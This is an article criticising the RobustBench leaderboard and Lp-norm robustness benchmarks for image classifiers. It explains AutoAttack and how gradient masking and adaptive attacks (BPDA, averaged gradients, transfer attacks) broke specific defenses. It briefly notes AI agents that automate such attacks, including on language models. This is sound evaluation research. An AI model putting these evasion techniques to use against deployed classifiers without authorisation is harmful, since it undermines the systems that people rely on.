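# Criticisms of RobustBench and of Lp-norm robustness benchmarking

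## What a RobustBench score is and how it is produced

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers, machine-learning models that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. It ranks them by the share of test pictures they still classify correctly when an attacker may alter each picture slightly. Researchers from the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton University launched it in October 2020. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote that it was needed because the field had produced more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which of the proposed defenses made models more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail.

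An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. On RobustBench, it is a test image with a small change, kept within a fixed bound, that makes the classifier choose the wrong category. Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to such changes. RobustBench lists a network trained without any defense that correctly classifies 94.78% of the images in CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten categories), but 0% once the attacker may change them.

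### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. The attacker on RobustBench wants any wrong answer and knows the model completely, including its weights, which researchers call the white-box setting. The only limit is on the size of the change to the input, measured by an Lp norm.

RobustBench uses two norms from the Lp family. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, so a change to it is a list of 3,072 numbers, δ₁ to δ₃₀₇₂. The L-infinity norm is the largest of these numbers, ignoring signs. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm a change may have.

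Croce and colleagues set ε at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred categories, although the published L2 table covers only CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand categories, ε is 4/255 in L-infinity. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity ε of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture at once, each by up to eight steps.

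The L2 budget of 0.5 limits the overall L2 length of the change, measured with color values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can move each value by only about 2.3 of the 255 steps, but one who changes a single value can move it by half its range. Changing every value by eight steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the budget. Scores under the two norms are therefore not comparable.

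The maintainers did not derive these numbers from any application. They took thresholds that earlier papers had established, on the understanding that changes this small leave the true category of the picture as it was. (RobustBench also has tables for "common corruptions" such as fog. Those report average accuracy on degraded images and involve no attacker.)

### Why the score is an upper bound

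Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change, which makes it very hard to compute. Even if changes were limited to whole steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would have up to 17 options (from minus eight to plus eight), and the number of combinations would have nearly 3,800 digits. Some methods are more efficient than trying every combination, but Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and that exact methods do not scale to large networks.

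So evaluators attack the model instead. If an attack finds an allowed change to an image that fools the classifier, the classifier is not robust on that image. If the attack finds none, such a change may still exist, because the attack may have missed it. The share of images on which the attack fails is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which may well be lower.

Certification instead gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, by proving for some images that no allowed change can fool the model. RobustBench does not measure lower bounds because they are often far below the true value, especially for models that were not trained for certification. One unusual entry in the RobustBench table, a small five-layer network, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But its clean accuracy is only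 44.73%, and the models near the top of the table have no proven lower bound.

### AutoAttack, one attack at a time

The standard test on RobustBench is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They wanted a test that would not depend on how much skill or effort the inventors of a defense put into tuning the attacks against it. On 49 deterministic models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points.

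The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. In the guide to the *RobustBench* software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show a run on 50 images with only the first two attacks. The model classified 46 images correctly before any attack. The first attack succeeded on 19 of these and the second on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 images, a robust accuracy of 52%.

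**APGD with cross-entropy loss** comes first. It is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), for years the most popular white-box attack. PGD uses a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. Its weakness is that the user has to choose the step size, which then stays fixed. APGD (the A stands for "Auto") starts with a large step, twice the budget, so that it explores widely before refining. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check have raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

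Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has a flaw when an attacker uses it. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each category and converts these scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but its confidence in them approaches 100%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

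**APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss** is the remedy. In its basic form the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1 − z_3),

where z_y is the logit of the correct category, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong ones, and z_1 and z_3 are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Any constant that multiplies all the logits cancels out of the fraction, so inflated confidence no longer hides the gradient. A model by Atzmon and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy at 79.67% with the cross-entropy attack and at 41.16% with the DLR attack.

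AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which steers the image toward one chosen wrong category at a time. It runs 100 steps toward each of the nine wrong categories that score highest on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong categories. Croce and Hein (2020) write in *AutoAttack*, the guide to their code, that they switched to targeted versions in August 2020 to make the test more accurate and able to handle datasets with many categories. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) describe the targeted variants as very effective but computationally demanding, and propose an untargeted attack that is nearly as effective and needs less computation.

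**Targeted FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces an error, whereas APGD looks for any error inside the budget. FAB succeeds if the change it finds fits the budget. It searches by approximating the boundary between the correct category and a target category as a flat surface and moving toward that surface. It too tries nine targets.

**Square Attack** runs last and is the only black-box attack in the group, meaning that it uses the model's output scores but no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. It is most useful when gradients are misleading. On a model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack alone lowered the robust accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. RobustBench treats such a success as a warning sign and flags the entry.

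On an ordinary model, the later attacks add little. Croce and Hein measured 59.54% robust accuracy on a widely used network by Carmon and colleagues with the DLR attack alone, and 59.53% with all four attacks. The full ensemble is meant to catch unusual cases, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack. When Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation of four models with different random seeds, robust accuracy varied by less than 0.02 percentage points. One of these runs took almost 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

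### Which models may enter

A fixed set of attacks is informative only about models on which those attacks can work. Croce and colleagues therefore place three restrictions on defenses. They argue that defenses that violate these restrictions often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model substantially more robust.

RobustBench generally requires models to have non-zero gradients with respect to their inputs. Some defenses round the input to a few coarse levels, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. Gradient-based attacks then fail, and gradient-free attacks are weaker. An expert can often get around the rounding with a custom attack, but the maintainers doubt that this work can be standardized. They also knew of no defense that achieved competitive robustness through zero gradients alone.

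The forward pass, the computation from image to answer, must be deterministic. A randomized model can give the same image different answers on different runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. The randomness also adds noise to the attacker's gradient estimates, and averaging over many runs helps but is not always enough. The maintainers grant that randomization can bring real robustness, but object that they cannot measure it reliably with a standard test.

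Finally, the model must not run an optimization loop at inference, solving a new optimization problem to classify each image. To attack such a model, an evaluator has to compute gradients back through the whole loop, which is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation, and usually ends up designing losses by hand.

The maintainers promise to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appear for the excluded kinds of model. They concede that the rules could bias research in the meantime. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model, at least privately, so that the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves.

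### Reading one line

The line below, for a model by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), was at the top of the CIFAR-10 table for L-infinity in April 2026.

| Column | What it holds | The top entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Position by best known robust accuracy | 1 |
| Method | Title of the paper, with notes | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*; 300 million additional synthetic images in training |
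| Standard accuracy | Clean accuracy | 93.68% |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | Share of images left after all four attacks | 73.71% |
| Best known robust accuracy | Lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation | 73.71% |
| AA eval. potentially unreliable | Warning that AutoAttack may have overestimated the model | No |
| Extra data | Use of additional training data | No |
| Architecture | Type and size of network | WideResNet-94-16 |
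| Venue | Where the paper appeared | ICML 2024 |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and the model classifies 9,368 of them correctly when they are unmodified. AutoAttack finds a change that causes a misclassification for 1,997 of those, about one in five, leaving 7,371, or 73.71% of the test set. The model's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 73.71%. By comparison, the 2018 model that made adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated as the model learns) the standard defense has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same table.

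The "no" under extra data appears next to a note about 300 million synthetic images, so the column evidently does not count images produced by a generative model. There are two columns for robust accuracy because other attacks sometimes find a lower accuracy than AutoAttack does. The second-placed model, MeanSparse, adds a component to the Bartoldson network and scores higher than that network under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. An attack that takes the added component into account lowers the score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the model by that figure. MeanSparse is also second on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, where its score falls in the same way from 44.78% to 42.25%. The leader there has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% best known robust accuracy.

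It is hard to tell how current the ranking is. The page has no last-updated date, but none of its CIFAR-10 entries has a venue later than 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the benchmark's code as 31 March 2025, but the website has a separate repository. The ranking includes only models that someone has submitted, so stronger ones may exist elsewhere.

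Even if a reader understands the arithmetic, the attack may not have been strong enough, and a better one might fool the model on some of the 7,371 images that survived. The threat model may not fit either, because few real attackers need to stay within 8/255, and Croce and colleagues themselves call Lp robustness necessary but not sufficient. It is also unclear what a rank shows when every model on the list has passed the same entry rules and faced the same known test. The doubts about norms and attack strength predate the benchmark. Gilmer and colleagues criticized the literature on Lp-bounded attacks in 2018. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke published defenses with attacks tailored to each one, then discussed AutoAttack.

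## Was the attack strong enough?

RobustBench runs the same four attacks on every model. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how that defense works. Much of the evidence that a fixed set of attacks cannot replace adaptive ones comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). The paper tested thirteen defenses from recent machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what its inventors had reported.

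In 2017 almost nobody tested a new defense with adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly everybody did, including nearly all of the thirteen groups of developers whose defenses were examined here. Many of them, however, reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to the new one. Tramèr and his co-authors made stronger attacks using existing techniques. When they sent the developers their results, all but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group had not replied.

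The successful attack varied by defense: some required a new loss, some required targeting a single component, and some required a black-box method because gradients did not work. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They broke all thirteen, but they had picked them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defenses in general. It does show that peer review and a well-meant adaptive test were often not enough to establish robustness.

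### Three arguments about AutoAttack

Reviewers of that paper objected that AutoAttack, which was then new, looked like a counterexample. The team replied with three arguments.

One criticism was that AutoAttack fails to break some defenses that a tailored attack can break. AutoAttack left the k-Winners-Take-All defense with 19% accuracy, while one team's tailored attack had reduced it to zero. That team's attacks also beat AutoAttack on at least three other defenses.

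The team also pointed out that AutoAttack applies only to ordinary classifiers. Five of the thirteen defenses, including "The Odds are Odd", try to detect and reject adversarial examples. An attacker then has to fool the classifier and the detector at once, and the hard part is finding a loss that captures both.

Finally, they argued that it is easy to build a defense that defeats AutoAttack. If FAB and Square Attack both fail on a model, one can add a layer that hides the gradient from the other two attacks, for example by rounding its input. AutoAttack will then fail, although an expert could easily get around the rounding.

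RobustBench's entry rules address part of this criticism. The leaderboard ranks only ordinary classifiers, so the point about detectors shows a limit of AutoAttack but doesn't cast doubt on any listed score. The rounding layer breaks the rule against zero gradients, so the team's example, as they described it, could not enter. Croce and colleagues have also built warnings into AutoAttack for models that violate a restriction.

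But a gradient can be non-zero and still be useless. One of the thirteen defenses took the exponential of its output scores and then the logarithm. These operations cancel mathematically, but computing them makes the gradients numerically unstable, and the defense failed once the attackers removed the step. A rule requiring gradients to be "in general" non-zero does not clearly exclude such a layer.

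In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues ran an experiment close to the team's thought experiment. They took a network with about 5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and added two published defenses, JPEG compression and a "reverse sigmoid" that obscures gradients. AutoAttack's estimate tripled to 15.27%, even though they had extended AutoAttack to handle non-differentiable steps. An attack that removed the obstructing layer brought the figure back to 5.24%. When they added the same layers to a strong adversarially trained network, AutoAttack's estimate rose only from 60.04% to 60.72%.

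In its reply to the reviewers, the team also conceded that models relying on adversarial training usually need no adaptive attack. Most of the models in AutoAttack's original evaluation are of this kind. Adversarial training changes how a network learns but not how it computes an answer, so the doubt about the attack's strength applies mainly to leaderboard entries that add something new to the computation itself.

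### k-Winners-Take-All: a defense that passed the rules

k-Winners-Take-All, by Xiao and colleagues, is an entry of that kind. It replaces the function that a neural network normally applies to the outputs of each layer. If y is the list of outputs, the new function is

φ_k(y)_j = y_j if y_j is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise.

In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer keeps only the largest tenth of its outputs. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs a layer keeps, and every such swap makes the result jump. The inventors wanted this effect because it deprives an attacker of useful gradients.

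Tramèr and colleagues changed one image slightly in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct category's score and the next highest. The gap alternated between almost flat stretches and jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. A gradient describes only the slope of the stretch where the image sits, not the jumps, which matter far more. When the team ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, where the defense's inventors had used at most 40, the loss swung up and down and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

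Yet the model satisfies all three of RobustBench's restrictions. Its gradients are not zero, it contains no randomness, and it runs no optimization loop. Successive evaluations at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 went as follows:

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inventors' own attacks | 50.0% (figure cited by Tramèr and colleagues) or 52.4% (cited by Croce and colleagues) |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 random restarts | 7.40% |
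| Tramèr and colleagues' averaged gradients | 0.16% |

The two starting figures differ, so the rows may not all describe the same trained network, but the direction is plain enough. For the last row, the attackers stopped relying on the slope at a single point. They estimated the average slope over the surrounding region,

g(x) ≈ average of ∇L(x + δ) over random δ,

where L is the loss and each δ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. They used 20,000 noise samples for the estimate, which smoothed out the plateaus and showed the general direction in which the loss rises. A hundred steps in that direction were enough. The surviving 0.16% is also far below what adversarial training achieves without the new function, so the defense had made the network worse.

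Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack did not fail completely. It cut the claimed figure by almost two thirds without anyone studying the defense. But the resulting 18.50% was still a badly wrong estimate of the model's robustness.

### The reliability flag, and what it missed

The maintainers added a warning for cases like this. A black-box attack has less information than a white-box attack, so it should normally do worse. If it does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients. AutoAttack therefore flags a model whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached, which is more than 20 additional images on a test set of 10,000. In the RobustBench paper, the k-Winners-Take-All model was the only entry flagged.

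The flag appears only if Square Attack succeeds, so a defense that obstructs the gradients goes unflagged when Square Attack is also too weak to find the remaining adversarial examples. MeanSparse, which ranks second on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables, is an example.

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. For each internal feature, the operation removes small deviations from the feature's average value and lets larger ones through. The idea is that small deviations matter little for classifying the picture but help the attacker. Within the band of small deviations, the operation's output is constant, so its gradient is zero.

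The standard way around such a layer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real network, then works backward to compute the gradient, replacing the layer with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. Often the replacement can pass its input through unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but points in a useful direction.

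On CIFAR-100, the network that MeanSparse modifies has a robust accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack. With MeanSparse's operation added, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 44.78% under AutoAttack, but it was only 42.25% under APGD with BPDA, slightly below the original network's. BPDA also turned the apparent gain into a loss on CIFAR-10. RobustBench shows the reliability flag as not raised in both cases. On CIFAR-100, APGD with BPDA left about 250 fewer images correctly classified than AutoAttack did, while Square Attack cannot have fooled the network on more than 20 images that AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks had missed.

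RobustBench's second column for robust accuracy worked as intended here, because the maintainers rank MeanSparse by the lower figure. But the case shows that an AutoAttack score can be off by enough to change the order at the top, even when AutoAttack gives no warning. Of the 38 entries on the CIFAR-100 table in April 2026, only four, including MeanSparse, had a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack accuracy. For the other three, the difference was 0.11 points or less. This is weak evidence that AutoAttack is accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, since two figures may be equal only because nobody has tried another attack.

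Better automatic warnings may be possible. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a screening tool that correctly identified gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool misses, which one would need to know for a case like MeanSparse.

### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

A larger gap appeared in 2024 for a defense called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who proposed it, had reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The defense makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them, and feeds them into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the categories, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores.

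CrossMax works on a table with one row per layer and one column per category. It subtracts the largest value in each row from that row, so that a very confident layer can't dominate, and then does the same for each column. A category's final score is the third-highest value left in its column, so an attacker who fools one or two layers gains little.

This defense seemed credible. It had held up against AutoAttack, and its gradients looked meaningful. Following them from a blank image toward the category "cat" produced an image with the features of a cat, as earlier researchers had seen with truly robust models.

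Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its inventors' code and attacked it on 100 test images per dataset. Their estimates of accuracy fell step by step, with a margin of two to four points on most of them:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as the inventors ran it | 61.8% | 47.9% |
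| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, together with an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Of the steps beyond AutoAttack, a transfer attack lowered accuracy the most on CIFAR-10. It replaced CrossMax, which had been masking the gradients, with a plain average, found adversarial examples for that simpler model, and tested them on the original. On CIFAR-100 this lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, slightly less than switching from AutoAttack to the long PGD run did.

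Two existing tests would have revealed this. The first plots the loss around an image, and here the plot was full of spikes. The second, by Zimmermann and colleagues, retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. Any failure to find one must be due to the attack. The inventors' evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

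This defense has a random forward pass, which RobustBench does not accept, so the result does not discredit any score on the leaderboard. It is better evidence about AutoAttack as a general tool, which many researchers run outside the benchmark. Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, co-wrote the paper, which states that running such standard tools is not enough.

Adaptive attacks can have errors too. A bug in an earlier version of the re-evaluation let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size, which made some of its conclusions wrong. Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

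### Why the maintainers keep a fixed test

Croce and colleagues, who maintain RobustBench, do not dispute most of this. They argue that they can estimate robustness accurately "mostly without adaptive attacks" if they restrict which models may enter. They describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and they invite outsiders to submit any evaluation that finds a lower accuracy. They also say that they run additional attacks when an evaluation is flagged, and that they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it using similar compute. They credit the NeurIPS reviewers with making their discussion of the two approaches more balanced.

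The best argument for a fixed test is that, in practice, it gives every model the same minimum scrutiny by someone other than its inventors. An earlier site, RobustML, collected claims about defenses and relied on the community to attack those defenses. Too few people did, and the site no longer gives a full picture of the field. Adaptive attacks take expert time, and researchers get little credit for breaking one more defense.

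This is convincing for comparisons of similar networks, but less so for new ideas. The restrictions remove many designs that would fool AutoAttack, but they did not exclude k-Winners-Take-All or MeanSparse, and the invitation to outsiders depends on the same scarce labor that RobustML lacked. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still names evaluations that lack rigor as a frequent obstacle to progress, even on small perturbations.

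### Can adaptive attacks be automated after all?

Much of the dispute would disappear if software could design a tailored attack for each model. Yao and colleagues noticed that adaptive attacks tend to reuse the same parts, and collected these into a library of attack algorithms, loss functions, and ways of simplifying a network, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA. Their program first looks for a simplified version of the model that is easier to attack. It then tries many combinations of attack algorithms and loss functions on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on more images, and repeats until one is left. The program outputs a sequence of attacks chosen for that model.

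The program clearly beat AutoAttack on ten of 24 defenses, finding adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. The largest gain was on a model with a detector, whose accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack and 26.87% under the program. The program reduced the accuracy of a version of k-Winners-Take-All to 2.31%, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack, even though the program's designers had removed from its library the method most similar to the one that had already broken that defense.

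Five of the 24 models were top entries from RobustBench at the time. On these, the program improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.08 points, and in one case it did slightly worse. Yao and colleagues suggest that a tailored attack may have little to exploit in these models, because they improve adversarial training and don't contain a new kind of defense. They also point to the program's limited library of attacks. Every attack it chose for these models was a variant of APGD, which AutoAttack already uses. The result supports the accuracy of those five scores but doesn't prove it.

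Language models can automate attacks with fewer restrictions, since they can read a defense's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 cleaned-up versions from a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. In March 2025, the best agent succeeded on 21% of the research implementations. It often got stuck before it could start the attack itself, as it got only 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. When the gradients were misleading, it never found the remedy.

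In the July conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported 30% for a single newer model, Claude Opus 4, and 37% for several agents combined. On the course exercises, the combined figure was 87%. Models have improved much since then, so these numbers are best treated as a lower bound on current performance. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented attacks on language models with success rates of up to 80%, compared with at most 50% for existing methods.

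The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was too strong, though full automation for image defenses remains unproven. The benchmark's success criterion is too coarse to settle the question for RobustBench. The attack that exposed MeanSparse on CIFAR-100 would count as a failure because it left accuracy at 42.25%, more than half of the model's clean accuracy of 75.13%. An agent that checks leaderboard scores would have to reliably find errors of one or two points.

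### Checking a score

To judge how far to trust a particular entry, a reader can take the following steps, starting with those that need only the website.

1. Compare the AutoAttack column with the best known accuracy, and read the note under the paper's title to see which attack produced the lower figure. If the two are equal, look in the paper for a serious adaptive attack that failed.
2. Look at the reliability flag. A raised flag means that the score is probably too high. Six of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries have "Unknown" in this column, which offers no reassurance at all.
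3. Find out what the model does when it classifies an image. If the inventors changed only the training, AutoAttack is likely to be close. If they added a layer, a filter or a new way of combining outputs, look for an attack that removes or approximates that part.
4. If the entry modifies another model on the list, compare the two by their best known accuracy. A gain that exists only under AutoAttack may come from the attack.
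5. With access to the model, run the attack with more steps and more restarts, and then with an absurdly large budget. At half the full color range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray, so accuracy should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the attack is broken.
6. Before believing a much lower figure, confirm with separate code that the altered images stay within the budget and that the original model, not a simplified copy, gets them wrong.

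## Does a norm bound describe a real attacker?

Even if robust accuracy were measured exactly, it would apply only to an attacker who follows RobustBench's rules and makes tiny changes to random test images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) whether anyone would attack a real system that way. They found the same kind of rules in well over fifty papers, many of which presented their defenses as improvements in security.

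### Describing the attacker first

Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to define the threat model before choosing a measure of robustness. They start with the attacker's goal and knowledge. If the attacker can reach the goal without fooling the classifier, a more robust classifier may not help much. The order in which the attacker and defender act also matters, because a defender who sees the attacks before building the model can train on them.

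The remaining questions are where the attacker starts and what they may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases:

| Permitted input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways no human can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
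| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks real to a human | Walking past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain content or function | Sending an advertisement past a spam filter |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

The attacker in the boxing example may not care about being subtle, because viewers want to see the match and will put up with odd cropping or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues, writing in 2018, looked for a real product, service or system that an attacker could fool only with undetectable changes. They found no compelling case, but accepted that a realistic one might still emerge. Subtlety often helps, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't be subtle may still succeed with a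 visible change or a different starting image.

Ad blocking is perhaps the closest real case to a norm-bounded attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that online advertisers alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers. An advertiser controls every pixel and wants the ad to keep its appearance. But advertisers also design their own ads, so they aren't limited to tiny changes to a random image.

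Lp budgets are a poor match even for changes people can't see. Hardly anyone would notice a picture shifted sideways by one pixel. But wherever a black pixel replaces a white one, the color values change by their full range, and even one such change exceeds both of RobustBench's budgets for CIFAR-10. Two images at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different, one almost unchanged and the other badly damaged. Raising the budget doesn't solve this, because it admits the damaged images along with the subtly changed ones.

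### Easier ways to cause an error

Papers on defenses often motivate their work with an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle a missing sign anyway. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

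An even simpler method is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. By this measure, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench and TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training from 2019, both make the model easier to attack. Based on the clean accuracies that RobustBench lists, the attack would take an average of about 19 tries against the undefended network, 16 against the top entry, and seven against TRADES.

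Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defense then available for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Madry and colleagues had trained the model to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker change any pixel by any amount, except those within two pixels of a bright part of the digit. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and it made an error after a median of six queries.

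These attacks do not refute Madry and colleagues, who had claimed robustness only to small changes. Carlini and colleagues write that an attack outside a defense's stated threat model does not break the defense, but is useful research because it may show that the defense has limited practical value. Likewise, a model that fails when someone draws a line on the image may still have the robust accuracy listed on RobustBench.

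### How common would attacks have to be?

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume that a defense that increases errors on ordinary test images makes a system less secure. Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees in a separate section of the paper. In his view, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He recommends choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to appear, since assuming they never appear is usually too optimistic and assuming they always do is usually too pessimistic. The paper includes an example from his earlier work in which a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

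The same calculation works for RobustBench. Suppose an attacker alters a share p of all inputs. A model with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r then has an overall accuracy of

(1 − p) × c + p × r.

Croce and colleagues list the undefended network at 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and the top entry at 93.68% and 73.71%. The top entry has the higher overall accuracy if

p > (94.78 − 93.68) / (94.78 − 93.68 + 73.71) ≈ 1.5%.

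TRADES, with 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, has a threshold of about 15.7%. Most of the improvement since then comes from higher clean accuracy. With the top entry's robust accuracy and its own clean accuracy, TRADES would still have a threshold of 11.8%. The top entry's threshold is therefore not very sensitive to errors in AutoAttack's evaluation. If its true robust accuracy were only 50%, its threshold would rise to about 2.2%.

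The threshold is much more sensitive to what the attacker does. The calculation assumes that the attacker alters random test images, stays within 8/255, knows the model completely and finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. It also treats all errors as equally serious. The threshold would rise if the attacker could only send queries, because the undefended network would get some of the altered images right. If the attacker instead drew lines or covered signs, both models might fail equally often, and the undefended network would then be the better choice at any p below 100%. A more accurate undefended network would also raise the threshold.

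### Would a detector catch the attack?

The calculation also assumes that nothing screens the images before they reach the classifier. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it changes images so much that a simple detector can spot them. They multiply an attack's success rate against the unprotected network by the share of altered images that the detector misses:

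success under detection = attack success rate × detector's miss rate.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform to represent an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to tell altered images from normal ones by the strengths of these waves. The black-box version uses only the image, not the network's internal values.

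On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every image, but the black-box detector caught all the altered images, so the attack's success rate under detection was 0%. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, also fooled the network every time, and their success rates under detection were 53.33% and 42.67%. Both look for the smallest change that causes an error, which is usually tiny on an undefended network. Most of AutoAttack only has to keep the change within a set budget. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on other datasets and still found AutoAttack less successful under detection than the older attacks.

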